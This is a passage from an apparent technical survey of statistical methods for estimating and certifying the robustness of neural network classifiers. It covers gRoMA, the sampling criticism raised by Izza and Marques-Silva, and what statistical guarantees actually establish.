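Most earlier methods estimate an average over the population instead of covering every radius. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* calculates upper and lower limits on the average safe radius, but only over a fixed test set. In 2019, Mangal and colleagues proposed considering pairs of similar inputs from the operational profile and limiting how often the network's output changes too much between them. They planned to find the areas where this could happen by analysing the network as a program, then use importance sampling inside those areas, but they had not yet finished the software.

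*GREAT Score* (2023) averages a local robustness score over generated pictures. Its theorem requires about 3.2 million pictures to estimate that average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schumacher and Huber, 2024) gives a guarantee for any classifier on a random input with a random disturbance. The guarantee's error can be made as small as desired with enough data.

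Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) present *gRoMA*, a tool that estimates robustness separately for each class. They ran RoMA, the bell-curve method described earlier, on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures per class and averaged the results over the pictures the network classified correctly. Their score is the chance that a small random change moves the network's confidence in the class by less than 0.07. Aeroplanes scored highest, at 99.91%, and cats and ships scored lowest, at 99.52%. Each class took less than 21 minutes.

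Levy and colleagues report that the chance of an error above five percentage points was below 0.16% for every class, and below 0.0005% for five of them. These figures are too optimistic. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 points for 100 pictures at 95% confidence. Levy and colleagues got a smaller margin by assuming that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, and they estimated the standard deviation from the same 100 pictures. If 6% of a class had a score of zero, the sample would miss all of them 0.2% of the time. The sampled scores could then be nearly equal even though the estimated average was about six points too high.

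The five-point tolerance is also much larger than the 0.39-point gap between the classes, so the comparison cannot establish that aeroplanes are more robust than cats. Most of the aeroplane pictures showed one model, the Airbus A320-200, so they are a poor sample of aeroplanes in general. Levy and colleagues say that the method needs representative pictures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes RoMA and gRoMA for checking compliance with AI regulation, warns that the results are only as reliable as the sampling.

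### Whether sampling can certify robustness

Izza and Marques-Silva argue that testing a limited sample of regions cannot guarantee robustness in the untested ones, because every classifier has non-robust inputs near its decision boundaries. A random sample either finds one of these inputs, which confirms what was already known, or misses them all, which leads the evaluator to conclude wrongly that the classifier is robust. The two researchers make the same criticism of the annual verification contest and call efforts to certify robustness futile.

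Their simplest example has one input number and two classes. A standard program learned the classifier from five examples, at 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and the predicted class changes at about 0.6946. The classifier is robust at a radius of 0.005 around all five examples, since the closest to the boundary, 0.7, is 0.0054 away. But it is not robust at that radius for inputs between about 0.6896 and 0.6996.

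This is a good argument against inferring from five passes that the classifier is robust everywhere. But if the five examples were a random sample, a statistician would infer with 95% confidence only that less than 45% of inputs are non-robust. If future inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true share is 1%, so that claim is weak but correct. With about 300 passes, the claim would be that less than 1% of inputs are non-robust. This is slightly false here, since the share is 1%, but 300 random inputs would all miss the band only about 5% of the time, which is the error rate the method allows.

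The criticism is also too strong for formal proofs. A proof that the network gives one answer throughout the region around a particular photograph remains true even if the network has a boundary elsewhere. Izza and Marques-Silva start from a published definition that requires a constant answer within "some set" around any input, but then use the same radius for every input. If the radius can vary, inputs very close to a boundary can still have a small safe region. Brau and colleagues define certification in this more limited way, as a radius for a given input.

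Statistics are still needed even when individual photographs have proofs. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that the share of test photographs with a proof is itself an estimate of a probability over all inputs.

Izza and Marques-Silva accept that methods based on an input distribution can provide probabilistic guarantees, so the remaining disagreement is partly about the word "certify". In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) agree that existing work does not achieve provable guarantees, but recommend aiming for provable statistical ones. A statistical certificate should state the radius, distribution, limit and confidence, because "robust" alone suggests that there are no failures.

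Their objection is strongest when the inputs do not follow the assumed distribution. Inputs that are unlikely under that distribution can still occur, and an attacker can deliberately choose them.

Even without an attacker, a small percentage of non-robust regions can contain many inputs. If a fleet of cars reads a million signs a day, a limit of 1% allows up to 10,000 of those signs to fall in non-robust regions. The number misread could be far lower, but calculating it requires the average failure probability, which this kind of guarantee does not provide. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also warns that statistical guarantees can miss rare events and are difficult to combine with other evidence about a larger system.
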